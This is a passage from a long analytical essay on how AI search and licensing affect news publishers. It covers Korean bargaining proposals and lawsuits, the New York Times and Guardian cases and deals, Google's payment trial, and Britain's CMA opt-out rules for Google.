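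Another possibility is that Koreans check what chatbots tell them. *AI로 묻고 검색으로 확인* (변, 2026) reports that about 16.5 million people used both ChatGPT and Naver in September, and attributes the growing overlap to worries about AI errors. *챗GPT 커져도 네이버 안 떠났다* (이, 2026) puts the share of ChatGPT users who also use Naver at 91%. But these numbers are weak evidence of checking, because people also use Naver to shop or find a restaurant, and a very large share of almost any group of Koreans would use it.

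If people check answers on Naver, they may read the article there too. Koreans who say in a survey that they opened the original source could mean a page on Naver. The 56% would then overstate visits to newspapers' own sites, even if everyone remembered correctly and answered honestly.

As with the 42% average, people may have reported more clicks than they made, and "often" is vague enough that someone who opens two links a week might choose it.

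### Two proposals for collective bargaining

*AI에 뉴스 주권 빼앗길라* ("AI could take our news sovereignty"; 서, 2026) reports that speakers at a seminar in the National Assembly's office building on 22 July proposed a "news suppliers' association". Two Democratic Party lawmakers and the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association organised the seminar. Lee Woo-tak, an adjunct professor at Sogang University, said Korean publishers had spent about twenty years handing control of editing and distribution to portals and now risked becoming similarly dependent on AI platforms.

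Kim Kyung-tae of the AI association set out a plan for public media to lead the new body, which would bargain with AI companies for its members. It would set technical standards, track how much news each company used and for what purpose, and charge different rates for training, quotation, display and rewriting. A colleague suggested a central hub that would hold publishers' articles in a standard format and check the identity of every company that wanted them.

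A hub like this could show publishers who had taken an article, which they often can't find out today. But it would work only if AI companies had to use it, because companies that can already read the same articles on the open web have little reason to register and pay. Commercial newspapers might also hesitate to let public media negotiate for them, since a broadcaster with public funding can better afford a low price.

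Cho Young-shin, a professor at Dongguk University, argued on 7 December that publishers should charge AI services for using articles in answers instead of for training, according to 홍 (2026), in *AI 답변에 쓰인 뉴스, 사용량 따라 대가 매겨야* ("AI companies should pay for news in answers according to use"). His reason was that these services increasingly fetch and summarise articles when someone asks a question. He said visits to publishers from Google search had fallen by about 40% in the year to July.

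Charging for use fits the warning about AI search much better than charging for training. A training fee would stay the same however many people later asked about the news, while payments under Cho's scheme would rise as AI answers replaced more visits.

It is hard to count how much an AI service uses each newspaper's work. Chatbots often failed to cite the BBC even when the questions came from its articles, so if payments were based on citations, the newspaper that broke a story could get nothing while a rival that rewrote it got paid. Paying for every article an AI service retrieves would be fairer, but publishers would need access to the company's records and would still have to decide how to reward whoever did the original reporting.

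Cho also wants publishers to negotiate jointly with companies such as Google and OpenAI. By his count, publishers and AI companies have made 230 deals since 2023, and about 71% went to publishers in the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the remaining 67 or so, South Korea has one, between Google and the news agency Yonhap. Smaller Korean publishers are unlikely to get good terms on their own.

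He asked for a legal basis for joint bargaining and a way to settle disputes. Without that legal basis, competitors who agree on a price can violate competition law, which is presumably one reason he wants the Fair Trade Commission in his proposed working group. The group would also include three other government bodies, publishers, and Korean and foreign AI companies.

Neither proposal is legally binding, and the government has interests on both sides. Since August 2025 it has backed a national AI model, whose developers would benefit from cheap Korean text. The Reuters Institute describes payment for news used in AI training as unsettled. South Korea's AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated material. Readers can learn from a label that a machine wrote a summary, but not who did the reporting.

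### The broadcasters' lawsuits

The country's three main terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, went to court instead, suing Naver in January 2025 and accusing it of training its generative AI on their news without permission. At the final hearing on 1 December 2026, they put their losses at between 41 billion and 47.7 billion won (roughly $30 million), according to *지상파 3사·네이버 'AI 무단학습' 소송 내년 2월 선고* (이, 2026). They based this on what the news cost to produce and on a 2025 study of how to price AI's use of news. Production cost is a debatable measure of their losses, because the broadcasters would have made the programmes anyway and could still broadcast them after Naver used them.

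Naver argues that training is more than simple copying and that its existing contracts gave it the right to use the material. It had already relied on its terms of service at the first hearing in September 2025, according to asiae.co.kr's *First Hearing in AI Lawsuit Between Three Major Broadcasters and Naver*. A Naver official told asiae.co.kr that the company had not trained on articles without publishers' consent since changing those terms in June 2023.

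If the court accepts Naver's reading of the contracts, the agreements that brought Korean news to a large audience will also have allowed the portal to use that news to build AI. Publishers elsewhere could learn from this when they sign licensing deals, since a clause that seems harmless may also cover products that don't exist yet.

On 4 February 2027, the Seoul Central District Court plans to issue the first Korean ruling on whether a technology company may train AI on publishers' work. If the judges accept the broadcasters' method of calculating damages, other publishers will probably cite it when they negotiate.

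The same broadcasters sued OpenAI in the same court on 23 February 2026, seeking damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement, according to asiae.co.kr's *Three Terrestrial Broadcasters File First Copyright Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The case was still undecided in early December. OpenAI says its training is fair use, and asiae.co.kr's *Terrestrial Big Three File First Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* identifies proof of concrete harm as the key issue. Harm may be hard to prove because many other things have reduced news traffic.

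Both lawsuits centre on training, so a win for the broadcasters might not stop AI services from using new articles in live answers. Cho sees the problem as more about fairness than copyright, and he may be right about live answers.

### What do the portal years show?

South Korea's experience suggests that newspapers don't quickly disappear once people read them somewhere else, and that people can remember a news brand without visiting its site. Trust in several Korean newspapers, including the Hankyoreh and the JoongAng, rose this year. About the same share of people pay for online news in Korea as in other countries, as the gap between 19% and 17% is too small to mean much. That is surprisingly good after two decades of free news on portals, though it doesn't show how much Koreans pay or to whom.

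But Naver shows the whole article with the newspaper's name on it and pays the newspaper, which AI search usually doesn't do. Korean publishers' survival on those terms is weak evidence of how they would do if readers saw only a summary with a few links. We also don't know how they would have done without portals. They might have built up millions of subscribers of their own or reached far fewer people.

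The clearest lesson from South Korea is that a platform can gain power over the publishers that rely on it. Korean publishers kept an audience and some income, but Naver could change its rules, and for more than two years there was no review process for admitting new outlets. Newspapers that came to rely on fees from AI companies could end up just as dependent.

The Guardian and the New York Times have more to lose from such an arrangement because so much of their revenue comes from readers. They are also better placed to negotiate. Cho mentioned the Times as a publisher with bargaining power that small Korean outlets lack.

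Korean publishers might find it easier to act together than English-language publishers would. AI services depend heavily on Korean newsrooms for detailed daily coverage of the National Assembly, and those newsrooms work under one country's laws. For a big international story in English, AI services can draw on newspapers in half a dozen countries.

The Guardian is especially vulnerable because of its readers abroad. Someone in Ohio or Seoul may first come across it through a search, and if an AI answer uses its reporting without making the name noticeable, that person may never learn that the newspaper exists. A Korean newspaper, by contrast, is a familiar name at home even to people who only read it on Naver.

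## What are the two newspapers doing about it?

The New York Times is suing AI companies that it says took its journalism without paying, but it is also selling the same journalism to Amazon. The Guardian has a deal with OpenAI, the main company the Times is suing. Both papers are also looking for readers outside Google, but the results they have published so far are small.

### The case against OpenAI and Microsoft

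The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to build products that compete with it. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the main question without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November but had not ruled by 11 November.

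The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted articles is fair use, the American rule that lets people copy a work without permission for some purposes. Judges weigh four factors, and the most important here are probably whether the copier made something new from the work and how much the copying harms the market for the original.

OpenAI says its models learn from articles and don't reproduce them. Its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That low rate is a good answer to the complaint that ChatGPT gives out Times articles verbatim, but it does little to answer the complaint about lost visits, because a summary in new words can also replace a visit. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so it may be least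 able to prevent the kind of harm described in Seoul.

The Times has unusually direct evidence that AI products compete with newspapers. In a message that became public in September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from "largely substitutive" AI products, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*. One executive's opinion doesn't show how many readers the Times has lost, but it is awkward for OpenAI, which has to argue about market harm. Turley has been friendlier in public, saying at an event with Condé Nast in July 2025 that publishers' work deserved "so much more real estate" in ChatGPT, according to Digiday's *As AI reshapes media, The New York Times taps former Google exec*.

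OpenAI also accuses the publishers of confusing training with ChatGPT's web browsing. It has a point, since the publishers' own request for a ruling covers only training. But PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that, in opposing the companies' requests, the publishers argued that fetching articles for live answers isn't fair use either. Stein may therefore have to consider both uses.

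The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither party, told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If Stein agreed, the Times would lose on training but win on the use that replaces the most visits.

The American government has taken OpenAI's side. The Justice Department told the court on 1 September that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to Newsday's *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). Stein doesn't have to follow that statement, and the publishers asked him to give it no weight because they say it ignored the evidence in the case and the views of the US Copyright Office.

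Stein's rulings this year have been on narrower points. Rijo reports that OpenAI's page about the lawsuit lists two 2026 orders that narrowed the claims. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) says that in October Stein also barred the book authors in the combined case from relying on a study of market dilution, the idea that large amounts of AI-written work reduce demand for human writing. That order does not decide the newspapers' claim, which is mainly that AI products directly replace their work.

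### Is the lawsuit worth its cost?

Sulzberger has put the cost of the Times' AI litigation above $20 million, but the possible winnings are far larger. The news publishers want damages for each of the 10.8 million works they say the companies infringed. American law sets a minimum of $750 for each qualifying work, which would come to $8.1 billion if all of them qualified. Nearly a third of the articles came from the Times, according to Deccan Chronicle's *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026). Its share would therefore be roughly $2.5 billion, and even a 1% chance of winning that much would be worth about $25 million.

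The sum could end up much smaller. OpenAI disputes who owns millions of the articles and whether the publishers registered them properly, and it objects to counting damages article by article. If the court treated each day's newspaper as a single work, the Times' three million or so articles would count as a few thousand or tens of thousands of works, depending on how far back they go. At the minimum of $750 each, 10,000 works would bring in $7.5 million, less than the lawsuits have cost. The court could award more than the minimum, but the Times can't be sure it would.

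A win could also be worth more than the damages, because AI companies would then need permission for future training. A loss would make it harder for any American newspaper to charge them for training on its articles.

### Perplexity and the middlemen

The Times' lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in December 2025, is closer to the warning in Seoul. Perplexity runs an AI search service that it calls an answer engine. The Times accuses it of copying articles to answer users' questions. The Times also accuses it of putting the newspaper's name on information that Perplexity's system made up, an accusation that concerns trust as well as money.

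The Times may face a defence like the one Perplexity is using in a similar case. Perplexity asked a judge in New York to narrow a lawsuit by CNN, arguing that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. Newspapers don't want to sue their own readers, but if courts accept that argument, the person responsible for the copy might be whoever typed the question.

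The Times is also going after companies that it says pass articles along. In November, it and a group of regional papers accused Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of being a "dealer" that sells scraped news to AI companies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. The publishers also allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of its Bing search index, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). The courts have not settled either accusation. If they are true, blocking OpenAI's crawlers would not have been enough to keep articles from OpenAI, because it could get them without visiting the newspaper's site.

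### What have the newspapers sold?

In May 2025 the Times agreed to license its journalism to Amazon for several years. The deal covers news articles, recipes and sports coverage from The Athletic. Amazon can use them to train its models and can show summaries and short extracts in products such as its voice assistant, Alexa.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. That is less than 1% of the Times' revenue, which is currently running at about $3 billion a year. It equals the revenue from about 150,000 to 190,000 digital subscribers, who pay an average of $130 a year each, and the Times gained 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter. The Amazon money costs little to earn, but subscriptions matter far more to the company.

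The Guardian blocked OpenAI's training crawler in 2023 and made a deal with the company in February 2025. The deal lets ChatGPT use the Guardian's current reporting and archive, and show short summaries and extracts that credit the newspaper. The Guardian also got access to OpenAI's technology for its staff and products. In its announcement, the Guardian did not give a price or say whether OpenAI could train models on the articles, so outsiders can't compare the terms with Amazon's.

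Being credited in ChatGPT may help the Guardian more than it would help the Times, because someone who sees the Guardian's name often enough might eventually go to its site and contribute. But this depends on people noticing the name and acting on it, and AI services still send news sites very few visits. Neither newspaper has published how many readers, subscribers or supporters its deal has brought in.

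### Can a newspaper sue one AI company and sell to another?

The Times is suing OpenAI while selling its journalism to Amazon. The two are consistent because the paper objects to the terms on which AI companies use journalism, not to AI itself. Graham James, a spokesman for the Times, said in September that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly".

The Amazon deal may help the Times in court. Part of the argument about market harm is whether unpaid copying damages a market for licences, and Amazon's payments are evidence that such a market exists. Hendrix reports that one outside brief, from the Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA, argued that licences for AI training are workable. OpenAI can reply that a company may pay to get reliable access or avoid being sued, among other reasons, so paying doesn't mean the law required it.

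In October OpenAI accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday" with its lawsuit. The Times does want money, and Sulzberger has been open about wanting a fair price for journalism. Whether the payday is undeserved depends on whether the copying was legal, which Stein has to decide.

Critics have a better case when they compare the deals with the warning in Seoul. Someone who asks Alexa for the news and hears a summary of a Times article has no more contact with the newspaper than if Google had written the summary, although the Times has earned something from the answer. The Guardian's deal is harder to reconcile with the warning, because ChatGPT is an AI search service and the Guardian is helping to improve its answers. Its best defence is that ChatGPT would answer anyway, as OpenAI's model did with the BBC's stories, so by refusing, the Guardian might have lost the credit and saved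 very few visits.

The two newspapers' strategies also affect each other. Every newspaper that licenses its work to OpenAI reduces OpenAI's need for the Times, since ChatGPT can answer many of the same questions from the Guardian's articles. But the Guardian also gains from the Times' lawsuit without paying for it. If the Times wins, OpenAI will need more licences, and the Guardian can ask for more money when its contract is up for renewal. If OpenAI wins, the Guardian will still have something to sell, such as reliable access and the right to show extracts, but probably at a lower price.

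### The Times tries AI search itself

In the summer of 2026 the Times began testing AI-written summaries in its website's search feature. *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reports that a small share of visitors saw a new page with excerpts from Times stories, links to them and a summary of what the paper had reported. This was the first time the news operation had shown readers AI-generated text that no journalist or editor had handled. Wirecutter was testing a similar tool, Wirecutter Finder, which gives summaries and tips based on its product recommendations.

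A reader who gets an answer this way may not open an article, which is what publishers complain about when Google does it. But the reader is still on the Times' site, so the company can show an advertisement or offer a subscription. It also doesn't have to share credit for the answer, and it learns what the reader wanted to know.

The test worried some of the paper's journalists. Management had told their union about it in July, during talks over a new contract, and the union says the test breaks the Times' own standards on AI. Jim Luttrell, who chairs the union's unit at the paper, called the company's AI policies "meaningless" because management can change or ignore them at will. He said AI summaries had contained "embarrassing mistakes" every time anyone had used them.

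Judging by the tests of chatbots, that overstates the problem, but the worry is reasonable. Drawing only on Times stories should prevent some of the errors caused by finding the wrong source, but a summary could still present an old story as current. The Times also has more to lose than Google from a bad answer, because it charges readers for accuracy. As Tani points out, the paper's political enemies could spend all day trying to trick the tool into writing something stupid.

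The union wants a contract that requires human oversight of AI. This would make the search tool impractical, because nobody can edit each answer before the reader sees it. The union also wants the employees it represents to get 22.5% of the money from licensing deals for AI training. If all of Amazon's reported payments counted, their share would be about $5 million a year. The Times calls the search tool experimental and has published no results, so we don't know how accurate the summaries are or whether people who see them read fewer articles.

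The Times is also preparing for readers who never reach its site. Christine Liang, who led its technical search optimisation for seven years, now oversees AI and "off-platform discovery", or helping people find the Times' work on other companies' services. She wrote that she would make sure the work reaches "readers — and agents — wherever they are", according to Digiday's *Publishers are rebuilding their newsrooms for the post-Google era*. Agents are AI programs that look things up for people. The year before, the Times hired Adam Greenberg, who had led search and AI partnerships at Google, to manage its dealings with technology companies.

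Having people who understand these services is sensible, but agents don't form reading habits or buy subscriptions. Liang's work will bring the Times readers only if the agents' users learn where the information came from and want more of it.

### Finding readers without Google

The Guardian's newest idea is to reach readers through opinion writers who already have large followings. Bokkenheuser, its American editor of talent partnerships, signs up those who share the paper's progressive outlook. She told Scire that the Guardian pays them to write and to promote its work, and promotes theirs in return. They include Robert Reich, a former American labour secretary with a very large following on Substack, and Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist who had not written for the Guardian before.

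The Guardian's American edition gained more than 22,000 subscribers in its first month on Substack. That is a decent start, but small compared with the 500,000 people in the US and Canada who already pay to support the paper. If one in 20 of the new subscribers became a supporter, the Guardian would gain only 1,100. Some of the 22,000 probably support it already.

Substack is another technology company, so the Guardian could come to depend on it as it once did on Google. However, publishers who leave Substack can take their list of email addresses with them. This gives the Guardian a much more direct relationship with its Substack subscribers than with its followers on social networks or viewers of the video podcast that its American edition launched this year.

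Bokkenheuser's reason for all this was that "search has basically disappeared as a form of discovery for our readers." Taken literally, that doesn't fit Similarweb's figures, which show 25.7 million search visits to the Guardian from the US in July. But many of those visitors may have typed "guardian" into Google because they already knew the paper. If so, search could still bring plenty of visits while introducing few new people to the paper, and the visit counts wouldn't show the change. The Guardian could check this by separating searches that include its name from those that don't.

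Her colleague Jessie Willms, the American edition's search editor, has been more cautious about blaming AI. In May, she and Harry Clarkson-Bennett, formerly of the Telegraph, broadly agreed that AI only partly explained the lost traffic, according to Sitebulb's *Is AI Killing Publisher Search Traffic?* (2026). Sitebulb sells tools for search optimisation, so it has an interest in problems that publishers can fix. But if some of the loss comes from weak pages or from articles that nobody was looking for, the Guardian can win back a little of it through ordinary editing.

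The Times relies more on products that people use daily, such as its games, morning newsletter and podcasts. It also reaches other people's audiences, mainly through The Athletic, which has a distribution deal with the sports journalist Pablo Torre, according to The Rebooting's *reasons for optimism*. Videos by sports creators have brought The Athletic 50 million views, Digiday reported in August. A view on a video platform can last a few seconds and doesn't give The Athletic the viewer's email address, so the number measures reach rather than direct relationships.

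| Measure | Published result | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian's writer partnerships and Substack | 22,000 subscribers in a month | How many were new to the Guardian and later gave money |
| Guardian's American video podcast | No audience figures | Viewers who go on to visit the site or app |
| The Athletic's videos with creators | 50 million views | New accounts and subscriptions from viewers |
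| Times' AI search summaries | None | Accuracy, and whether users return more often |
| Times' work on AI discovery | None | Subscribers who first met the Times in an AI answer |

In the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO*, experts from the Guardian and the Athletic advised publishers in October to build brand authority, which the Guardian and the Times have both pursued for years. A brand has authority when people look for it by name or pick it out from eight links under a summary. The two papers already have this advantage over most newspapers, and it is hard to copy quickly.

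It is also hard to build when readers don't come across the paper. The Guardian is less well known in the US than in Britain, and Bokkenheuser thinks many Americans still don't know it after its more than ten years there. Paying well-known writers to introduce the paper is a reasonable response. But Scire says The Atlantic, an American magazine, tried something similar a few years ago and it didn't work out. One month of Substack sign-ups is too little to tell whether the Guardian will do better.

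## Can payments, regulators or joint bargaining repair the loss?

When an AI answer replaces a visit to a newspaper's site, the newspaper loses some income and a chance to win a regular reader. Any remedy can therefore be judged separately on whether it brings in money and whether it brings readers back. Google has started paying some publishers a little money, and Britain's competition regulator has ordered it to let all publishers keep their work out of AI answers. There is no good evidence yet that either measure has brought readers back.

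### Google's payment trial

Google has been paying about 100 digital publishers for what their work contributes to its AI answers in search and other products, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* (29 September 2026). One publisher earned more than $1 million over a year and another received roughly $50,000 to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026). Some small sites got less than $1,000 over several months.

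Little is known about the formula, except that publishers are supposed to earn more when their work contributes more. Google could measure that by counting links, estimating how much of an answer came from each page, or counting the people who saw the answer. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that participants find the payments hard to predict and struggle to track them from month to month in Search Console. When a payment falls, a publisher may not be able to tell whether Google used less of its work or changed the calculation.

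The hypothetical newspaper in the earlier example, which gets a million search visits a year, would eventually lose about $180,000 a year if a third of those visits disappeared. A payment of $55,000 a year would be eight times its lost advertising revenue but less than a third of its total loss. The New York Times receives $1 million a year from only about 7,700 digital subscribers.

Critics say payment schemes favour large publishers. The gap between payments of $1 million and $1,000 doesn't prove that, because a big publisher probably supplies more of the material for AI answers. But the smallest sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic, and a few hundred dollars won't keep a reporter employed. Google also chose who could take part, so thousands of other sites supply material for its AI answers and get nothing.

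A publisher that turns down Google's money must still opt out of AI answers separately to stop Google from using its work. According to Press Gazette, Google has threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they opt out. Google can reasonably decline to pay for articles it isn't allowed to use, but a publisher that opts out would lose the payment as well as its links in the answers, which makes opting out harder to afford.

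Google acknowledged in October that it pays news publications through a licensing programme, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). It isn't clear whether this is the same scheme. If these payments grow, they could pass the first test, but they would not help with the second, because a publisher paid by contribution earns most when AI answers rely on it most, whether or not anyone visits its site.

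### Charging for access

Publishers can also try to charge AI companies for each page their crawlers fetch. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a system for this in 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the site returns a price. The AI company can pay for the page or go without it, and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher.

Publishers' income from charging crawlers depends on how often the crawlers return. ScalePost's figures, mentioned earlier, imply at most 20 million requests per site in 30 days. At a tenth of a cent each, those would bring in up to $20,000 a month. Actual income would be lower, because companies would fetch fewer pages if they had to pay for them. A company can also fetch an article once, keep a copy and use it to answer thousands of people, so income from a per-page charge rises much more slowly than the number of lost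 visits.

Google is the biggest obstacle to charging for crawling. The British regulator CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports that Googlebot, Google's main crawler, made about half of all web crawls in May 2025. Googlebot also serves ordinary search, so a publisher that tried to charge Google for crawling would risk disappearing from the results. Charging works better against companies with separate AI crawlers, as long as they can't get the same articles from a middleman, as the Times accuses Brave of being.

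A more basic objection is that nobody should have to pay to repeat a fact, and newspapers themselves repeat facts without paying when they follow up each other's stories. That's a strong argument against letting anyone own facts, but a weaker one against charging for access to reporting. An AI company that wants today's reporting quickly, in full and in a reliable format is buying a service, even if anyone may repeat the facts afterwards.

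The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has sold news for well over a century. Its main customers are newspapers, broadcasters and other organisations, so it doesn't need many people to visit its own site. Julie Pace, AP's executive editor, told the Web Summit in Lisbon on 10 November that it was important to serve both traditional media customers and AI platforms, according to Editor and Publisher's *AP's top editor discusses the future of news distribution* (2026). An AI company that pays AP is another customer, but one that pays the Guardian may also keep readers away from its site.

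AP still faces some risk, because many of its traditional customers need readers, and a newspaper that loses income may cancel its agency subscription. But a fair price could repair most of the damage to a news agency, which may be why the only South Korean deal Cho counted was with Yonhap, another agency. The Guardian and the Times couldn't adopt the agency model without giving up much of their identity. About two-thirds of the Guardian's income comes from its readers, including those who buy it in print.

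### Britain's rules for Google

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025. This status lets the regulator set rules for a company with lasting market power without first showing that the company broke the law. On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed its first such rule. Google must let publishers keep their work out of its AI products, tell them how people engage with that work in AI search, and take reasonable steps to credit and link to it clearly.

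Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. A duty to let publishers choose page by page follows in March 2027, and the rule is due to last until October 2030. It covers AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, so the New York Times has the same rights over those answers as the Guardian. Google is not allowed to push a site down its ordinary results for opting out.

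Google had already offered its own opt-out worldwide by the end of August, but the rule means it can't simply withdraw that choice in Britain. The rule also covers fine-tuning (training a finished model further on selected material), though Google doesn't have to remove articles it has already used for this.

Publishers got some of what they asked for, as the table shows.

| What publishers wanted | Google's objection | The CMA's decision |
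|---|---|---|
| A choice for each page | Constant re-crawling and a confusing experience for users | Required from March 2027 |
| Control over fine-tuning for AI search | Google might judge the relevance of withheld pages less well | Required |
| Separate choices for training and live answers | Publishers could keep the traffic but refuse the training that makes AI possible | Not required |
| Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode | The two are merging into one experience | Not required |
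| A way to judge the quality of clicks from AI answers | Publishers already have the tools | Google must label these visits |
| Separate crawlers for search and AI | An extreme remedy with high costs | Rejected as disproportionate |
| Fair payment terms soon | None recorded in the decision | Left for later |

Some of Google's objections weakened during the process. It argued that a page-by-page control would force it to crawl sites constantly, but later told the CMA it could build one in nine months. The CMA had seen no evidence that the control would require more crawling.

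Google had a better point when it complained that it faces heavier restrictions than its AI rivals. The rule doesn't apply to ChatGPT, and if it made Google's answers worse, some people might switch. That could hurt publishers, because ChatGPT sends far fewer people to other sites than Google does. But Google can still write its answers from the many sites that don't opt out, so a large shift seems unlikely.

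Google also argued that strict rules on links would make search worse. The CMA's draft guidance had referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links, and that publishers could end up with fewer clicks. The CMA dropped the phrase because it was ambiguous and such sources are technically hard to identify.

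Better links probably wouldn't bring many readers back. In Pew's data, results pages with a summary got 70 fewer clicks on ordinary results per 1,000 visits than pages without one, and about 10 clicks on the summary's sources. Even if clearer links doubled the clicks on sources, they would recover only another 10 of the 70. Clear credit still helps readers check an answer, and it might help them remember a newspaper's name.

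### What the British rule leaves out

Publishers still struggle to decide whether to opt out. The problems, according to Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, are that publishers are included by default and lack the data to judge the risk of leaving. The CMA expects Google to add click figures to its AI search reports, which lacked them in June, according to Search Engine Journal. With those figures, and with visits from AI answers labelled, the Guardian could see whether those readers come back or contribute.

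Publishers still couldn't see how many readers the AI answers had kept away. The Guardian and a European publishers' group asked for figures showing how AI features affect traffic compared with ordinary search. The CMA didn't add these to its requirements, saying the data it already required would be enough for publishers to use the controls. That data may be enough for that purpose, but the missing figures would settle much of the argument about lost visits.

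DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, said Google's AI services should exclude publishers unless they chose to join, according to VideoWeek (2026). That default would shift power towards publishers more than anything the CMA ordered, because Google would have to persuade or pay them before using their work. It would also remove millions of useful pages whose owners don't mind being in AI answers but never look at their settings. Applying the default only to news publishers would avoid most of that harm, though somebody would have to decide which sites qualify.

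The rule against getting withheld articles by another route also has a gap. Google may not, for example, pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may still use open-source datasets, which anyone can download. The Guardian and the Financial Times objected that these could contain withheld articles. The gap probably matters more for training AI models than for answering questions about the day's news.

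On payment, the CMA is relying on publishers' right to refuse, which it expects will put them in a stronger position to negotiate. It says it will work on further measures for "a fair exchange of value" if needed. As an unusual last resort, British law would let the CMA ask each side for a final offer and choose one, if it had set fair payment terms, Google had broken them and ordinary enforcement had failed. Both sides would have a reason to make a moderate offer, because the CMA couldn't choose a figure in between. But it can't use this power without a rule on payment terms.

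On 17 June the CMA added a *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), which obliges Google to rank unpaid results, including those in AI features, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. That could protect publishers outside the payment trial if Google tried to favour those inside it, or those it pays least, but it doesn't oblige Google to send anyone more visitors.

### Why opting out alone won't bring readers back

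A newspaper can remove its articles from an AI Overview, but the overview will still appear on the results page. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help*, a post on a competition law blog, makes this its central objection to the British approach. It argues that the main harm comes from Google's "hoarding of traffic" on its own site, which Google can continue no matter how many publishers opt out.

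Suppose ten newspapers report the same vote in parliament. If one opts out of Google's AI summary, Google can still write it from the other nine. Each newspaper therefore does better by staying in and keeping its link, even if all ten would do better if there were no summary.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, summaries cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8%, which suggests that clicks would rise by about two-thirds if Google stopped showing summaries on those searches. A newspaper acting alone can get that gain only if it is the only source. Even all ten together might not get it, because parliament publishes its own votes and Google could summarise those. A joint exit would work best for investigations and local news, where the facts have few other sources.

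Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London also reject the British approach in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (2026). In their response to the CMA, they called for compulsory licensing. They argued that European copyright law had given publishers the right to refuse the use of their work or demand a fee, but Google's greater bargaining power had undermined that right. Compulsory licensing would fix this by making Google pay, but it would bring readers back only if the price were high enough for Google to show fewer summaries.

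Some supporters of the rule have more modest hopes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026), an American research centre on technology policy, told the CMA that the regulator's package of measures was unlikely to bring new competitors into search. It argued that the publisher rule was therefore important for limiting the effects of Google's power. Eugene Huang, who co-founded the AI company ProRata, called the CMA's decision "pretty historic" at a Press Gazette event that his company sponsored, but acknowledged that publishers hadn't got everything they wanted.

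The first real evidence should come from Google's compliance reports, due every six months for the first year. They must include data on how many publishers use the controls. The CMA also plans to monitor traffic and new deals with Google. If few publishers opt out, they may value their links in AI answers or be afraid to opt out, so the CMA will have to ask them why.

### The European investigation

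The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in December 2025 because it was concerned that publishers had no way to keep their work out of them. The Commission is also examining Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI, according to the Chinese technology site CBINews, which said the investigation was still under way in June 2026. European antitrust cases have no legal deadline and often take years.

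The Commission has a harder task than the CMA because it must show that Google abused a dominant position. If it succeeds, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue and order it to change its behaviour. Google's new opt-out may resolve the complaint that publishers had no choice, but not the complaints that Google used their work in the past without payment and that AI answers unfairly keep traffic on its own pages. Only the complaint about traffic could lead to an order that brings readers back.

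### Bargaining as a group

In Britain, the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News formed a coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) in February 2026. Its members want common standards for how AI companies use journalism and pay for it. It is unclear whether SPUR has yet won anything from an AI company.

Its members have different needs. The BBC is funded mainly by a licence fee and wants the public to know which work is its own. The Financial Times sells expensive subscriptions and has the most to fear from summaries of articles behind its paywall. The Guardian gives its articles away and needs people to visit. All three could agree on a standard for crediting sources, but they might put very different prices on a lost visit.

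The same three members answered the CMA's consultation separately but made many of the same requests. All wanted control over fine-tuning, which the CMA granted. They also wanted separate choices for training and live answers, and separate figures for each AI feature, but the CMA granted neither. Many other publishers asked for the same things, so SPUR wasn't solely responsible for the successes or the failures.

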